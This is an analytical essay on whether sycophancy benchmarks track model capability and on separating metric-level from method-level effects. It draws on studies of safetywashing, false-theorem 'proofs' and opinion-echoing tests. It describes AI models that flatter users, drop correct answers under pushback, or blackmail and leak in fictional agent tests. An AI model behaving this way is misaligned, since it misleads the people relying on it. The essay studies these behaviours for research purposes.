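# Whether an alignment metric tracks capability, and whether the work that improves it does

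## A metric that does not track capability, and the work that improves it

Large language models, which run chat assistants such as ChatGPT, often agree with people when they should not. A model may endorse a mistaken belief, take back a correct answer because the user objected, or praise work that deserves criticism. Researchers call this tendency sycophancy and count it as a failure of alignment. Alignment is how far a model behaves as its developers intend, as distinct from what it is able to do.

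Sycophancy matters to a wider dispute about alignment research, much of which also makes models more capable. Ngo (2024), in *Defining alignment research*, gives the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and the developer trains the model towards the highly rated ones. The technique makes models more obedient and also better at carrying a task through coherently. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) is named after the practice of presenting capability gains as progress on safety. A sceptic might conclude that alignment research is capability research under another name.

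Sycophancy looks like a counterexample to the claim that all checkable alignment work is capability work. When Ren and colleagues compared chat models, the more capable ones were generally more sycophantic (a correlation of −66.8% between capability and a sycophancy score on which higher is safer). Greater capability does not seem to remove sycophancy, so work that does reduce it must add something else. Researchers can check whether that work has succeeded by counting how often the model gives in.

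The reply is that people may do this work because customers complain. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) recounts that the company released an update to its GPT-4o model in April 2025 and withdrew it within days because it flattered users. A company with no interest in AI safety would have had reason to do the same. Ren and colleagues record a related objection, that alignment in practice means "business alignment", in which developers reduce human values to preferences, and preferences to the tasks that businesses pay for, such as code completion and copy editing. They list it among the intuitive arguments they distrust until someone takes measurements. But a correlation across models cannot settle the part of the objection about motives.

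The claim and the reply can both be true. Three questions need separate answers:

- Does the score rise with capability across models?
- Does a method that raises the score also raise capability?
- Would developers use the method anyway, because it makes the product more useful?

Metric-level decorrelation means that the score does not rise with capability across models. Method-level decorrelation means that the methods that raise the score do not also raise capability. Neither implies the other, and neither shows whether a developer would have funded the method anyway.

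Suppose that a team trains a model to work through a problem in writing before it responds to an objection. The model gives in less often, and it also solves more mathematics problems. This method would be capability work even if sycophancy got worse with capability across every model on the market. Now suppose that another team trains a model on a few thousand examples of polite disagreement. The model's alignment score improves and its mathematics score does not change, so the method has no capability spillover, meaning no effect on capability while it improves the alignment score. But customers like the result and more of them renew their subscriptions, so the developer would have commissioned the work even if it had no interest in alignment.

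Ngo attributes much of the confusion to people classifying research as "alignment" or "capabilities", when these are primarily properties of AI systems. Research is hard to sort this way because a discovery made for one purpose often turns out to serve another. The same confusion affects an older view, which *The case for a negative alignment tax* quotes from earlier work on large models: "Behaving in an aligned fashion is just another capability." (An alignment tax is the capability that a developer gives up to make a model behave better.) If this view means that models behave better as they get larger, the negative correlation for sycophancy counts against it. The correlation does not count against the narrower finding in the same passage, that large models can learn aligned behaviour without losing other skills, because that finding concerns what training can do to one model.

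The distinction matters for plans to automate alignment research, in which AI agents do a growing share of the work of making their successors safe. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) separates crisp research tasks, where experts reliably agree on whether an answer is right, from fuzzy ones, where they may not. Capability research has easier targets, because a team can train a model, run a benchmark and adjust. Alignment researchers cannot safely release a dangerous model to see what it does, so they must work from proxies and judge how good those proxies are. Carlsmith likewise expects alignment work to be easiest to evaluate when it raises a clear number, and hardest when people can only think about it (*Can we safely automate alignment research?*, 2025). Results from current models fit this pattern. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026)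 asked models which of two safety proposals experienced researchers preferred. The best model agreed with the researchers on 60% of 92 pairs, compared with an estimated 77% for humans and 50% by chance. But *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) reports that AI agents have already found training methods that reduce sycophancy on public benchmarks. If agents mainly speed up the checkable part of alignment research, it matters whether that part includes anything that ordinary product development would not have produced.

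Even so, sycophancy might be a poor guide to the rest of alignment. In *Towards Alignment Auditing as a Numbers-Go-Up Science*, Marks (2025) has an imaginary researcher say that sycophancy is more of a "test case" for a general solution than a problem to fix in isolation. Ngo replied that bad metrics are worse than none because they lead people astray. Marks agreed, but thought a carefully chosen metric could still guide the field.

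### Capability, usefulness and market pressure

Capability is what a model can do. Researchers often summarise it in a capability score, a single number that combines a model's results on tests of knowledge and reasoning. Usefulness is how much users value a model in practice, which depends on capability but also on tone, trust and reliability. Market pressure is a developer's incentive to change a model to win or keep customers.

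A developer might retrain an assistant that answers every question in nine paragraphs and apologises twice, so that it answers in two paragraphs and doesn't apologise. The retraining would add no knowledge, and the assistant's results on a medical examination or a set of algebra problems would stay the same. But people would find it pleasanter, use it more and cancel less often, so it would be more useful without being more capable. Developers put real effort into such changes. OpenAI, for example, described its five major updates to GPT-4o in the year after launch as focused on "personality and helpfulness". Capability can also rise with little effect on usefulness, as when a model gets better at graduate-level physics questions that hardly any of its subscribers ask.

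Market pressure also differs from usefulness, because it depends on what customers notice and act on. A user told that a weak business plan is brilliant may happily renew the subscription, then lose money a year later without connecting the loss to the assistant. Customers could therefore push a developer towards flattery as easily as away from it, and only evidence about users can show which they do.

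*Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* (Griffin, 2026) points out that a company can judge even vague work, such as a document on company culture, by its eventual effect on something measurable like profit. Alignment may have no equivalent that is safe to use, since nobody can release a misaligned superintelligence, observe the catastrophe and then correct the model. Sycophancy in today's assistants is an easier case, because developers can release a flattering model, hear complaints and withdraw it. That is one reason to be careful about generalising from sycophancy.

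### What counts as sycophancy

Three invented conversations show how varied the behaviour is. In one, a user asks whether the Volga or the Danube is longer, and the assistant correctly names the Volga. The user replies, "Are you sure? I always thought it was the Danube." The assistant apologises and agrees that the Danube is longer, although the user has given no evidence.

In another case, a user who mentions twenty years of organising tenants asks whether rent control works, and the assistant replies that it protects communities from displacement. When a landlord asks the same question, the assistant says that rent control shrinks the supply of housing. Either answer might seem acceptable on its own, so the fault is visible only when someone compares them.

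A user plans to remortgage the family home and open a shop for left-handed scissors in a village of nine hundred people. The assistant calls the idea bold and says that passion like this sets great founders apart. It has stated no checkable falsehood, but it has left out what the user most needed to hear, which is that the village probably has too few customers to support the shop.

These failures need different tests. A researcher can test the rivers case with an answer key, but the rent-control case requires matched pairs of users, and the scissors-shop case requires someone to judge the plan. The benchmark that Ren and colleagues used measures how often a model repeats the user's preferred answer, so it is closest to the rent-control case. Their correlation is weaker evidence about whether capable models abandon correct answers more readily or flatter more.

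Experiments support keeping the varieties apart. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) distinguishes sycophantic agreement from sycophantic praise. Let *c* be the user's claim, *y* the model's response and *y\** the true answer. Sycophantic agreement occurs when *y* = *c* although *c* ≠ *y\**. The researchers analyse a case only if the model gives *y\** when they ask it neutrally. This condition is important for any comparison with capability, because a weak model may accept a false claim that the Danube is the longer of two rivers only because it doesn't know which is longer. A test that counted this as sycophancy would partly measure knowledge of geography.

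*PARROT* (2025) summarises work by Cheng and colleagues, who use a broader definition. They include responses that spare the user's feelings by hedging, accepting the user's framing of a problem, or siding with whichever party to a moral dispute is asking.

Because agreement is often the right response, *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) counts only "inappropriate agreement" as sycophancy, which it defines as endorsing what users believe, want or think of themselves when the model should correct them, add a caveat or hold its ground. An automated grader first decides how well founded the user's claim is, then places the model's response on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit validation. It flags the response if the model failed to challenge a claim that warranted correction. The grader matched the majority verdict of three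 human judges on 275 of 299 examples. The flag does not catch the opposite error of contradicting a user who is right, so a developer who trained only against it could end up with a model that scores very well by objecting to everything.

### How developers make a chat model

Developers first pre-train a model to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of writing. The resulting base model has most of the knowledge that capability tests measure, but it continues text and does not reliably answer questions as an assistant would. Developers then train the base model on example answers written by people or by other models, which is called supervised fine-tuning.

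Next comes preference training, in which the model writes responses to a prompt, a scoring system rates them, and the developer adjusts the model to make higher-rated responses more likely. The ratings come from people or from models that imitate people's judgements, and developers call each source of ratings a reward signal. OpenAI combines many such signals, and the weight it gives each one shapes the resulting model. It considers, among other things, whether answers are correct, whether they are safe and whether "users like them". The last of these lets market pressure influence training directly.

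Researchers have also long suspected that preference training contributes to sycophancy. Anthropic researchers concluded in 2022 that it does not remove the behaviour and may encourage models to keep it, according to DeepLearning.AI's *The User Is Always… a Genius!*. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested one way it might increase sycophancy. They trained a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, with another model as judge, and wrote scoring instructions that either emphasised or played down values such as supportiveness and social harmony. After 1,000 training steps, inappropriate agreement was 2.95 percentage points higher with the instructions that emphasised these values. The researchers had picked the values because they seemed likely to favour sycophancy, and randomly chosen values moved the behaviour in both directions. The experiment therefore shows that emphasising such values can increase sycophancy,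 but it provides little evidence of how often scoring instructions have this effect.

A developer can also change a model's behaviour by editing the system prompt, the instructions the developer places before every conversation, which takes far less time than retraining. Many assistants also add stored facts about the user. Across 14 models, Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that placing a matching user profile just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by about seven percentage points. A sycophancy score measured without such a profile may therefore understate the sycophancy people encounter in daily use.

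Before release, developers run the new model on fixed sets of test questions, which OpenAI calls offline evaluations and treats as a proxy for usefulness. They then run A/B tests, in which a small share of users get the new version while the rest keep the old one. OpenAI compares thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. A/B tests can quickly show whether people like a model, but users may well give a thumbs-up to a flattering wrong answer.

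## How a metric's correlation with capability is measured, and what it shows for sycophancy

The −66.8% correlation that makes sycophancy look like a counterexample comes from a procedure that Ren and colleagues apply to any safety benchmark. They reduce each model's abilities to one number, then compare how the models rank on that number with how they rank on safety score. They used 26 chat models and 27 base models, all with openly available weights and none newer than 2024. They left closed models such as GPT-4o out of the main analysis, partly because some tests need word probabilities that are hard to get from those models.

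### From twelve tests to one capability score

The procedure starts with a table, *B*, with a row for each model and a column for each of 12 capability benchmarks. The benchmarks include MMLU (multiple-choice questions across academic subjects), GSM8K (school-level word problems), and MedQA (medical exam questions). The entry *B*ᵢⱼ is the score of model *i* on benchmark *j*.

A lead of five points may be large on one benchmark and trivial on another, so Ren and colleagues first standardise each column:

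*z*ᵢⱼ = (*B*ᵢⱼ − *μ*ⱼ) / *σ*ⱼ

Here *μ*ⱼ is the average score on benchmark *j* across the models, and *σ*ⱼ is the standard deviation, which measures how widely the models' scores vary. A *z* of 1 means the model scored one standard deviation above the average.

They then need a weight for each benchmark. Principal component analysis finds the set of weights, *w*ⱼ, that spreads the models out as widely as possible (the squares of the weights must add up to 1, or larger weights would always win). This set of weights is the first principal component. The capability score of model *i* is its weighted total over the 12 benchmarks:

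*s*ᵢ = Σⱼ *w*ⱼ*z*ᵢⱼ

Models that do well on one of these tests mostly do well on the others, so the score works as a measure of general ability. It captures 70.8% of the variance in test results among chat models and 78.3% among base models. The rest comes from differences between subjects, such as a model being better at mathematics than its medical knowledge would suggest. The scores are meaningful only for comparing models within this set, in which Mixtral 8x22B Instruct, the top chat model, scored 4.85 and the smallest Qwen-1.5 model scored −7.56.

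A plain average of the 12 results would probably have led to similar conclusions, as one of the researchers said in the discussion under their companion post, *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*. The weights have the advantage of favouring benchmarks that separate strong models from weak ones.

### Comparing the two rankings

Before comparing a safety benchmark with the capability score, Ren and colleagues reverse its scoring where necessary, so that a higher number always means a safer model. For sycophancy they count the answers that do not follow the user's view. They then calculate Spearman's rank correlation, which in the absence of ties is:

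*ρ* = 1 − 6 Σ *d*ᵢ² / (*m*(*m*² − 1))

Here *m* is the number of models, and *d*ᵢ is the difference between model *i*'s capability rank and its safety rank. *ρ* is 1 if the two rankings are identical and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. Ren and colleagues report *ρ* as a percentage, so −66.8% means −0.668.

For example, five models listed from most to least capable might have safety ranks of 5, 2, 4, 3 and 1. The differences between their capability and safety ranks are 4, 0, 1, 1 and 4, the squares of these differences add up to 34, and *ρ* is −0.7, which is close to the sycophancy result. A correlation of this size still allows exceptions, since the second most capable model here is also the second safest.

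To judge whether a correlation is large, Ren and colleagues compare it with correlations between tests of similar things. Scores on the mathematics sections of the SAT and ACT, two American college entrance exams, have a correlation of 81.5%. Pairs of capability benchmarks have an average correlation of 67.5% among chat models. A safety benchmark that tracks the capability score this closely adds little information beyond what a capability benchmark provides. Ren and colleagues count any correlation below 40% as low.

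| Benchmark | What the model has to do | Chat models | Base models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognise what people find morally acceptable | 82.2% | 70.3% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoid repeating common misconceptions | 81.2% | 69.7% |
| MT-Bench | Give conversational answers that people would prefer | 78.7% | 64.2% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Play text adventures without ruthless behaviour | −49.9% | −48.3% |
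| Sycophancy | Answer without echoing the user's view | −66.8% | −65.6% |

Scores on ETHICS, TruthfulQA and MT-Bench rose with capability, so those benchmarks can be used for safetywashing. The sycophancy score fell as capability rose, which is why its correlation with capability is negative. Its correlation with the computing power used in training was also −66.8%, so computing power alone would have given much the same result.

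Ren and colleagues describe the sycophancy correlation as both "low" and significantly negative. The second description is better. Any negative correlation falls below the 40% cutoff for "low", but −66.8% is as far from zero as the typical correlation between two capability benchmarks, so the models' capability predicted their sycophancy fairly well. The score was still decorrelated in the sense that matters for safetywashing, because it did not rise with capability.

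They suggest the table may reflect a difference between knowledge and propensity, but warn readers not to predict a correlation from this distinction without measuring it. ETHICS tests whether a model can recognise a moral consideration, while the sycophancy and MACHIAVELLI tests record what a model tends to do.

### The opinion test behind the figure

The sycophancy test comes from *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (2022), by Ethan Perez and colleagues at Anthropic. The questions have no correct answer. A user reveals a view or a political leaning and asks for the model's opinion on a related matter, and the score depends on how often the model picks the option that suits the user. Perez and colleagues tested models with up to 52 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model, usually used to measure its size) and found that larger models picked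 that option more often.

Wei, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models*, extended the finding to Google's PaLM models, using three of the question sets, on politics, philosophy and language research. Answers that matched the user's view became 19.8% more common between the models with 8 billion and 62 billion parameters, and another 10.0% more common at 540 billion. The models no longer favoured those answers when the researchers removed the user's opinion from the prompt.

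Wei and colleagues saw no obvious reason why larger models should be more deferential, but they suggest in a footnote that larger models may be better at working out which option matches the user's opinion. A very small model may fail to infer that a self-described libertarian probably opposes a new tax. It then answers more or less at random and seems less sycophantic than a larger model that made the inference. Ren and colleagues tested models as small as half a billion parameters, so some of the −66.8% correlation may come from small models that could not infer the user's opinion. Their figures do not separate this effect from a real increase in deference.

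Early evidence also suggested that model size was not the only influence on sycophancy. Training the smallest PaLM model to follow instructions raised its rate of answers matching the user's view by 26.0%, more than scaling from 8 to 62 billion parameters did. In preliminary experiments, Wei and colleagues saw no significant sycophancy in ChatGPT or Google's Bard, which they thought might be due to extra training data or hidden instructions in the prompt.

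Ren and colleagues did not expect the correlation they measured for sycophancy to hold as models improved. A footnote in *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research* notes that TruthfulQA had seemed less tied to scale among weaker models and became more tied to it among stronger ones, and adds, "A reasonable prediction is that we will observe the same for sycophancy." In the discussion, one of the researchers said that any such correlation depends on which models and capability benchmarks are used, and that they did not claim it would persist in more capable models.

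### Tests with a right answer

Mathematics offers a way to check, because a false theorem is false whatever the user believes. For *BrokenMath*, Petrov, Dekoninck and Vechev (2026) took problems from 2025 mathematics competitions and had a language model turn each one into a plausible but false statement. For example, a problem to prove that a certain polynomial has a nonreal root became a problem to prove that it has none. An International Mathematical Olympiad medallist revised the statements and discarded the poor ones, which left 501.

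The researchers asked 11 models to prove these statements. A response counted as sycophantic if the model missed the flaw and produced a "proof". An automated judge classified the responses, and it agreed with human labels on 95% of a sample of 240. The share of false statements that models "proved" ranged from 28.5% for GPT-5 to 70.1% for DeepSeek-V3.1.

Petrov and colleagues also gave each model the original problems and called the share it solved its "utility", though this measures only mathematical ability. Utility and sycophancy had a correlation of −0.68, so models that solved more of the problems were generally less sycophantic.

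This is the opposite of what Ren and colleagues found, although the two numbers look almost the same. A high score means less sycophancy in Ren and colleagues' study but more in Petrov and colleagues'. Under Ren and colleagues' convention, the *BrokenMath* result would be +0.68. The studies also use different formulas. Petrov and colleagues report Pearson's correlation, which is calculated from the scores themselves, rather than Spearman's, which is calculated from their ranks. Applying Spearman's formula to their published figures, with high scores meaning less sycophancy, gives about +0.74.

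The stronger models may have given in less often because they were better at noticing that a statement was false, not because they were less deferential. Nine of the 11 models gave in much more often on proof problems whose original version they had failed to solve. GPT-5's rate was 47.2% on those and 20.8% on the ones it had solved. Petrov and colleagues reply that even a weak model, Qwen3-4B, attempted to disprove the false statements 97.7% of the time when they told it to. That shows how readily the model follows instructions, but not that it knew which version was true.

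A better check uses only the problems that each model had solved, since the model had at least shown it could handle the mathematics. The published figures for those problems give a correlation of about −0.62 between utility and sycophancy, where a higher sycophancy score is again worse. Differences in knowledge therefore do not seem to explain the whole pattern, although 11 models are too few for a precise estimate. Ability also does not guarantee low sycophancy, since DeepSeek-V3.1 had the fifth-highest utility and the worst sycophancy.

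Ordinary factual questions give a similar result. Seo, Atanasova and Augenstein (2026), in *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy*, put about 42,000 questions to 14 open-weight models, first alone and then with a wrong answer suggested by the user. Their sycophancy rate counts only the questions that a model had answered correctly by itself:

sycophancy rate = answers that turned wrong / (answers that turned wrong + answers that stayed right)

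The more accurate models had lower rates, with a correlation of −0.73. A high rate is again bad, so this correlation would also be positive in the convention of Ren and colleagues. The improvement with size was strongest between one and ten billion parameters and levelled off beyond that, so the trend may be a poor guide to differences among the largest models. Larger models were no better at correcting their own mistakes when the user endorsed a different wrong answer.

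| Study | What counts as sycophancy | Measure of capability | Correlation as published | With high meaning safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ren and colleagues | Choosing the opinion that suits the user | General score from 12 benchmarks | −0.67 | −0.67 |
| Petrov and colleagues | "Proving" a false theorem | Original problems solved | −0.68 | +0.68 |
| Seo and colleagues | Dropping a correct answer | Accuracy on the same questions | −0.73 | +0.73 |

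The studies in the table also measure capability differently. Only Ren and colleagues use a general capability score. The other two measure ability on the same material they use to test sycophancy, which probably makes the relationship look closer than it would with a broader measure.

Multi-turn tests show the same trend as the factual tests. *Measuring Sycophancy of Language Models in Multi-turn Dialogues* (2025) reports that larger models keep their position for longer under repeated disagreement. Reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, keep it longest. In five-turn debates, OpenAI's o3-mini kept its position for 4.97 turns on average.

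Even when a sycophancy test has right answers, its scores can correlate with capability either positively or negatively. *Diagnosing and Mitigating Sycophancy and Skepticism in LLM Causal Judgment* (2026) describes a test in which models received misleading hints on 100 hard mathematics problems. GPT-5.1 followed the wrong hint in eight cases and the much weaker GPT-3.5 in none. The paper's explanation is that a model needs some skill to build a plausible path from its working to the wrong answer. On easier problems, GPT-3.5 followed the hints 24–32% of the time. This comparison of two models is only an illustration, but it suggests that a weak model can look principled on a test because the problems are too hard for it.

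*Disentangling Robustness and Sycophancy in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) compares six languages within each model, using only questions the model initially answered correctly. Models tended to give in more in the languages where they were more accurate. Because the comparison is across languages rather than models, this finding does not contradict Seo and colleagues, but it does count against the view that knowing more always makes a model harder to sway.

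### Ceilings and small samples

The design of a test can also hide sycophancy. *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (Jittham, 2026) tested whether the extra rounds of feedback typical of AI agents make sycophancy worse. Six models were asked whether 200 hotel reviews were genuine or invented, then were contradicted on each answer and asked to reconsider. All six became less accurate under this pressure and more inclined to call reviews genuine.

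GPT-4.1 seemed the most resistant. It dropped a correct answer in 13.0% of cases, compared with 18.0% for o3, OpenAI's reasoning model. But GPT-4.1 had already called 92.5% of the reviews genuine before any objection, so it had little room to switch more of them to genuine. Jittham calls this a ceiling effect and warns that it may make a model appear resistant to sycophancy. The rate is also a share of all 200 reviews, which makes a model look more resistant if it had fewer correct answers to lose. As a share of initially correct answers, the rates are about 23% for GPT-4.1 and 24% for o3.

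Jittham's claim that more capable models are affected more by the extra rounds has much weaker support. It holds for the OpenAI pair but not for the Anthropic and DeepSeek pairs, in which the reasoning model shifted less than its counterpart. Models' initial credulity was almost uncorrelated with their later capitulation (*r* = −0.16, *p* = 0.77). The paper's headline shift is 12.8 percentage points, but its results for individual models average 11.2. All six models were already old when the study appeared.

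With only six models, almost any correlation can arise by chance. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, found an apparent trade-off between two safety scores among seven models, with a correlation of −0.64. With 18 models, the correlation was +0.02. When they drew random groups of seven from the 18, a quarter of the groups had a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction.

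Their study is also the closest to a 2026 repeat of the work by Ren and colleagues, though it covers the safety of AI agents, not sycophancy. They built a capability score from MMLU and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and compared it with how reliably models avoided blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios. Among 21 models from 2024 and 2025, the more capable ones behaved worse, with a correlation of −0.44. In a larger set of 40 models, the correlation was −0.16. The difference could be due to chance, but it gives no reason to think that a negative correlation from 2024 is still as strong.

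Nobody seems to have repeated the full procedure for sycophancy on current models, but the available results show that today's leading models differ a great deal in how sycophantic they are. *Pander Score* (2026) measures how far a model's stated confidence in a claim moves with the view implied in the user's prompt. Among the flagship models it tested, scores ranged from about zero for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to +28 for Z.ai's GLM-5.2. Those two models are not equally capable, so differences in how their developers trained them may not explain the whole gap.

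### What decorrelation means when the tests disagree

Small changes in wording can move a sycophancy score as much as a change of model. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) cites an experiment by Laban and colleagues in which simply asking models whether they were sure made them change 46% of their classifications, averaged over ten models and seven tasks. Jittham used nearly the same words and saw changes in 4–11% of cases. Sycophancy tests also measure different behaviours, so a model could improve on one and get worse on another. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) runs three of them: Perez and colleagues' opinion questions, a test of whether models abandon correct answers, and ELEPHANT, which measures how far a model goes to protect the user's self-image.

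Ren and colleagues found the same problem with calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches its chance of being right. Among chat models, calibration had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy when measured by the Brier score, a common measure, but only 20.1% when measured by root mean squared calibration error. The Brier score adds calibration error to a second term that shrinks as a model becomes more accurate, so a model can improve its score by becoming more accurate even if its calibration error stays the same. Sycophancy tests with an answer key may similarly measure a model's accuracy as well as its deference.

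Whether a sycophancy metric correlates with capability depends on the test and the models. Scores on opinion questions were decorrelated from capability among the models of 2024. On false theorems and factual questions, safer scores correlate with capability about as strongly as capability benchmarks correlate with one another, so those tests are open to safetywashing by the standard that Ren and colleagues set. A stronger model's progress on them would be real but incomplete, since GPT-5 still "proved" more than a quarter of the false theorems.

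This weakens sycophancy as a counterexample, even without settling what a correlation across models can prove about methods. Sycophancy was appealing because researchers could check their work on it and scaling alone would not solve it. But the sycophancy tests that are easiest to check have an answer key, and more capable models have recently tended to do better on them. The case that sycophancy doesn't track capability rests mainly on opinion questions, where the best evidence comes from models that are now more than two years old.

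## Why a correlation across models does not show what work moves the score

Suppose researchers settled on one sycophancy test and found no correlation between its scores and capability across fifty current models. They still would not know what produced the scores, because the models also differ in how they were trained. Some developers train hard against sycophancy, some ignore it, and others may make it worse while trying to make an assistant pleasant. A correlation across models mixes the effect of capability with the effects of these choices.

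### Capability and targeted work in one equation

A simple equation keeps the two influences apart:

*S* = *a* + *bC* + *dW*

*S* is a model's safety score, with higher meaning safer, and *C* is its capability. *W* is the amount of work the developer aimed at this one property, such as special training data or a new reward signal. The constant *a* is the starting level. *b* is the change in the score when capability rises by one unit and targeted work stays the same, and *d* is the change when targeted work rises by one unit and capability stays the same. Real scores are much messier, but the equation is enough to show the problem.

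Take six invented models with capabilities of 1 to 6, and let *S* = 70 − 5*C* + 10*W*. Each unit of capability costs five points of safety, and each unit of targeted work adds ten. Developers might spread the work in several ways:

| Targeted work on the six models | Safety scores | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 65, 60, 55, 50, 45, 40 | −1 |
| 0, 1, 1, 2, 2, 3 | 65, 70, 65, 70, 65, 70 | +0.29 |
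| 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 65, 70, 75, 80, 85, 90 | +1 |

Capability lowers the score by the same amount in every row. Yet the correlation in the middle row is below the 40% cutoff that Ren and colleagues use for "low", so a reader might conclude that capability hardly affects this property. In the bottom row, the next model up would score five points lower than the last one if its developer only repeated the previous amount of work, even though the correlation makes it look as if scaling will improve the score.

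The slope of a straight line fitted to each row equals *b* + *dk*, where *k* is the average rise in targeted work for each extra unit of capability. In the three rows *k* is 0, about 0.54 and 1, so the slopes are −5, about +0.4 and +5. The slope becomes positive when *k* passes 0.5, where the extra work on more capable models exactly offsets the harm that capability does. This change in sign comes entirely from the developers' habits, since the safety property stays the same.

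An observer who knew only the six pairs of capabilities and scores could not tell which equation produced them. The bottom row also fits *S* = 60 + 5*C*, with no targeted work. If that equation were right, scaling would make models safer and developers could leave the problem alone. Under the original equation, scaling makes models less safe, so developers have to keep adding targeted work to stay ahead of the effect.

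Work that every developer does equally is even harder to detect. If all six models in the top row received three units of targeted work, every score would rise by 30 points and the correlation would remain −1. Ren and colleagues found a similar pattern in calibration. Chat models had a calibration error 11.5% higher on average than base models, which suggests that chat tuning damaged calibration. But the correlation between calibration and accuracy was low for both groups, and the researchers saw no major change between them.

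### Differences between developers

Real developers seem to differ in ways that capability does not explain. When Wang and colleagues extended their comparison of AI agents, the negative correlation between capability and avoiding blackmail and leaks did not hold among the models they added. The correlation there was +0.54 for the first six models and +0.01 for the next 13, though much of the change could be due to chance.

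Wang and colleagues' comparison of developers is more informative. Among the more capable models, scores for avoiding blackmail and leaks ran from 0.01 to 1.00, nearly the whole scale. After they adjusted for capability, the developer's identity accounted for roughly a third of the remaining variation in how models ranked. For resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's refusals, it accounted for more than half. Among each developer's own models, the correlation between capability and safety was positive for some developers and negative for others. Wang and colleagues warn against reading these results as causal, because each developer contributed few models and their capability score may miss skills that agents need. The pattern is still what one would expect if *W* varied a lot between companies.

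The negative correlation for sycophancy on opinion questions could have a similar cause. *W* can be harmful as well as helpful, because preference training may push a model towards agreement. If developers did more of this training on their larger models, sycophancy would rise with capability even if capability had no effect. This is unlikely to be the main explanation, because the correlation was almost the same in base models, which had no tuning for chat. Differences in the pre-training data could still contribute.

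The scoring format also affects the correlation, and the equation leaves it out. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks. For tests of reasoning, comprehension and refusal, they estimated how strongly a shared concept and a shared format, such as multiple choice or free answers marked by another model, each predicted that two benchmarks would rank models alike. Format was the stronger predictor, with a coefficient of 0.275 against 0.138 for concept. A sycophancy test marked by a language model might therefore correlate differently with capability than a multiple-choice version would, even if no model's behaviour changed. Desai and colleagues stress that their approach detects such patterns but does not explain their causes.

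### The objection and the reply

In an early comment on *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, shash42 objected that correlations across existing models reflect how AI has developed so far more than they reflect the benchmarks. Later models are usually more capable, and they may also include more safety work because researchers have had more time to develop it. Capability and safety work would then rise together, as in the bottom row of the table.

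The commenter also considered a benchmark of dangerous knowledge about weapons, on which more capable models scored as less safe. If developers started removing this knowledge from their new models, the correlation could turn positive without any change to the benchmark. Anyone could also make a benchmark look independent of capability by deliberately including more models that had received safety training.

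One of the paper's authors, posting as adamk, agreed that nobody should take the correlation as evidence of an intrinsic or causal link, but defended it as a practical first step towards finding out which safety problems will persist as models grow. The author thought it better to compare models within a "model class", meaning models made with the same mix of techniques, or even within a single family. An earlier draft of the paper discussed this idea at greater length.

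In the invented example, the proposal works for the middle row. The second and third models each received one unit of targeted work and score 70 and 65. The five-point gap is the true effect of one unit of capability. Comparing the fourth and fifth models gives the same estimate. But no two models in the bottom row received equal work, so this comparison is impossible there.

It is hard to tell which real models had equal work. Developers rarely publish how much effort they spent on a single property, and two chat models may have little in common beyond the label. Adamk expected base and chat models to show clearly different correlations, but found a smaller and less consistent difference. This could mean that chat tuning matters less than the objection assumes, or that "base" and "chat" are too broad to count as classes.

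Some later work has used the correlations less cautiously. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) labels nine benchmarks from Ren and colleagues, including sycophancy, "safetywashing-proof". The label fits the 2024 models on which Ren and colleagues measured the correlations, but it may not fit newer ones. A method could also still raise one of these scores by making a model more capable. Even a perfect comparison within one class would measure only *b*, the effect of more capability on the score, and not the effect of any particular fix on capability.

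### Measuring a fix on one model

To find out what a method does, researchers have to apply it to a model and compare that model with the version they started from. For the purposes of the dispute about alignment work, they need to measure three changes:

- Δ*S* = *S*(after) − *S*(before), the change in the alignment metric
- Δ*C* = *C*(after) − *C*(before), the capability spillover
- Δ*U* = *U*(after) − *U*(before), the change in usefulness

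The comparison is fair only if the method is the sole difference. For example, if a fix adds ten thousand training examples, the control should be the same model after training on ten thousand ordinary examples. Otherwise Δ*C* will include whatever the model would have gained from any extra training.

Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, asked researchers to report the first two quantities, two years before both men worked on the safetywashing paper. They call capability spillover "capabilities externalities". They compare two hypothetical improvements to the same model, one that raises only the safety metric and one that also raises general capability. They regard the first improvement as clearer progress, because a more capable system may avoid more accidents but can also do more damage. They therefore advise researchers to improve the balance between safety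 and capability, and the more cautious among them to aim for almost no spillover. Their recommendations do not include measuring usefulness.

A correlation across models cannot substitute for measuring Δ*C*. The most capable model, in the bottom row of the table, has a capability of 6 and received five units of targeted work. Perhaps the work had no spillover, and the model would have had a capability of 6 anyway. Or perhaps each unit of work added half a point of capability, and the model would have reached only 3.5 without it. The table lists finished models, so its numbers and the correlation of +1 are the same in both cases. Testing the model before and after the work would show which case is true.

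The equation does not include usefulness, so we cannot infer Δ*U* from the correlation either. Desai and colleagues found that models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones. A developer that trained its model to refuse more could therefore easily lose users while the model's results on mathematics and medical questions held steady.

Researchers already make some of these measurements. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) reports scores on eight tests of reasoning and knowledge for every version of its model, to check whether better behavior might come from damage to the model. On most tests the scores stayed within a narrow range, so severe damage is an unlikely explanation for the results, though capability could still have risen or fallen slightly.

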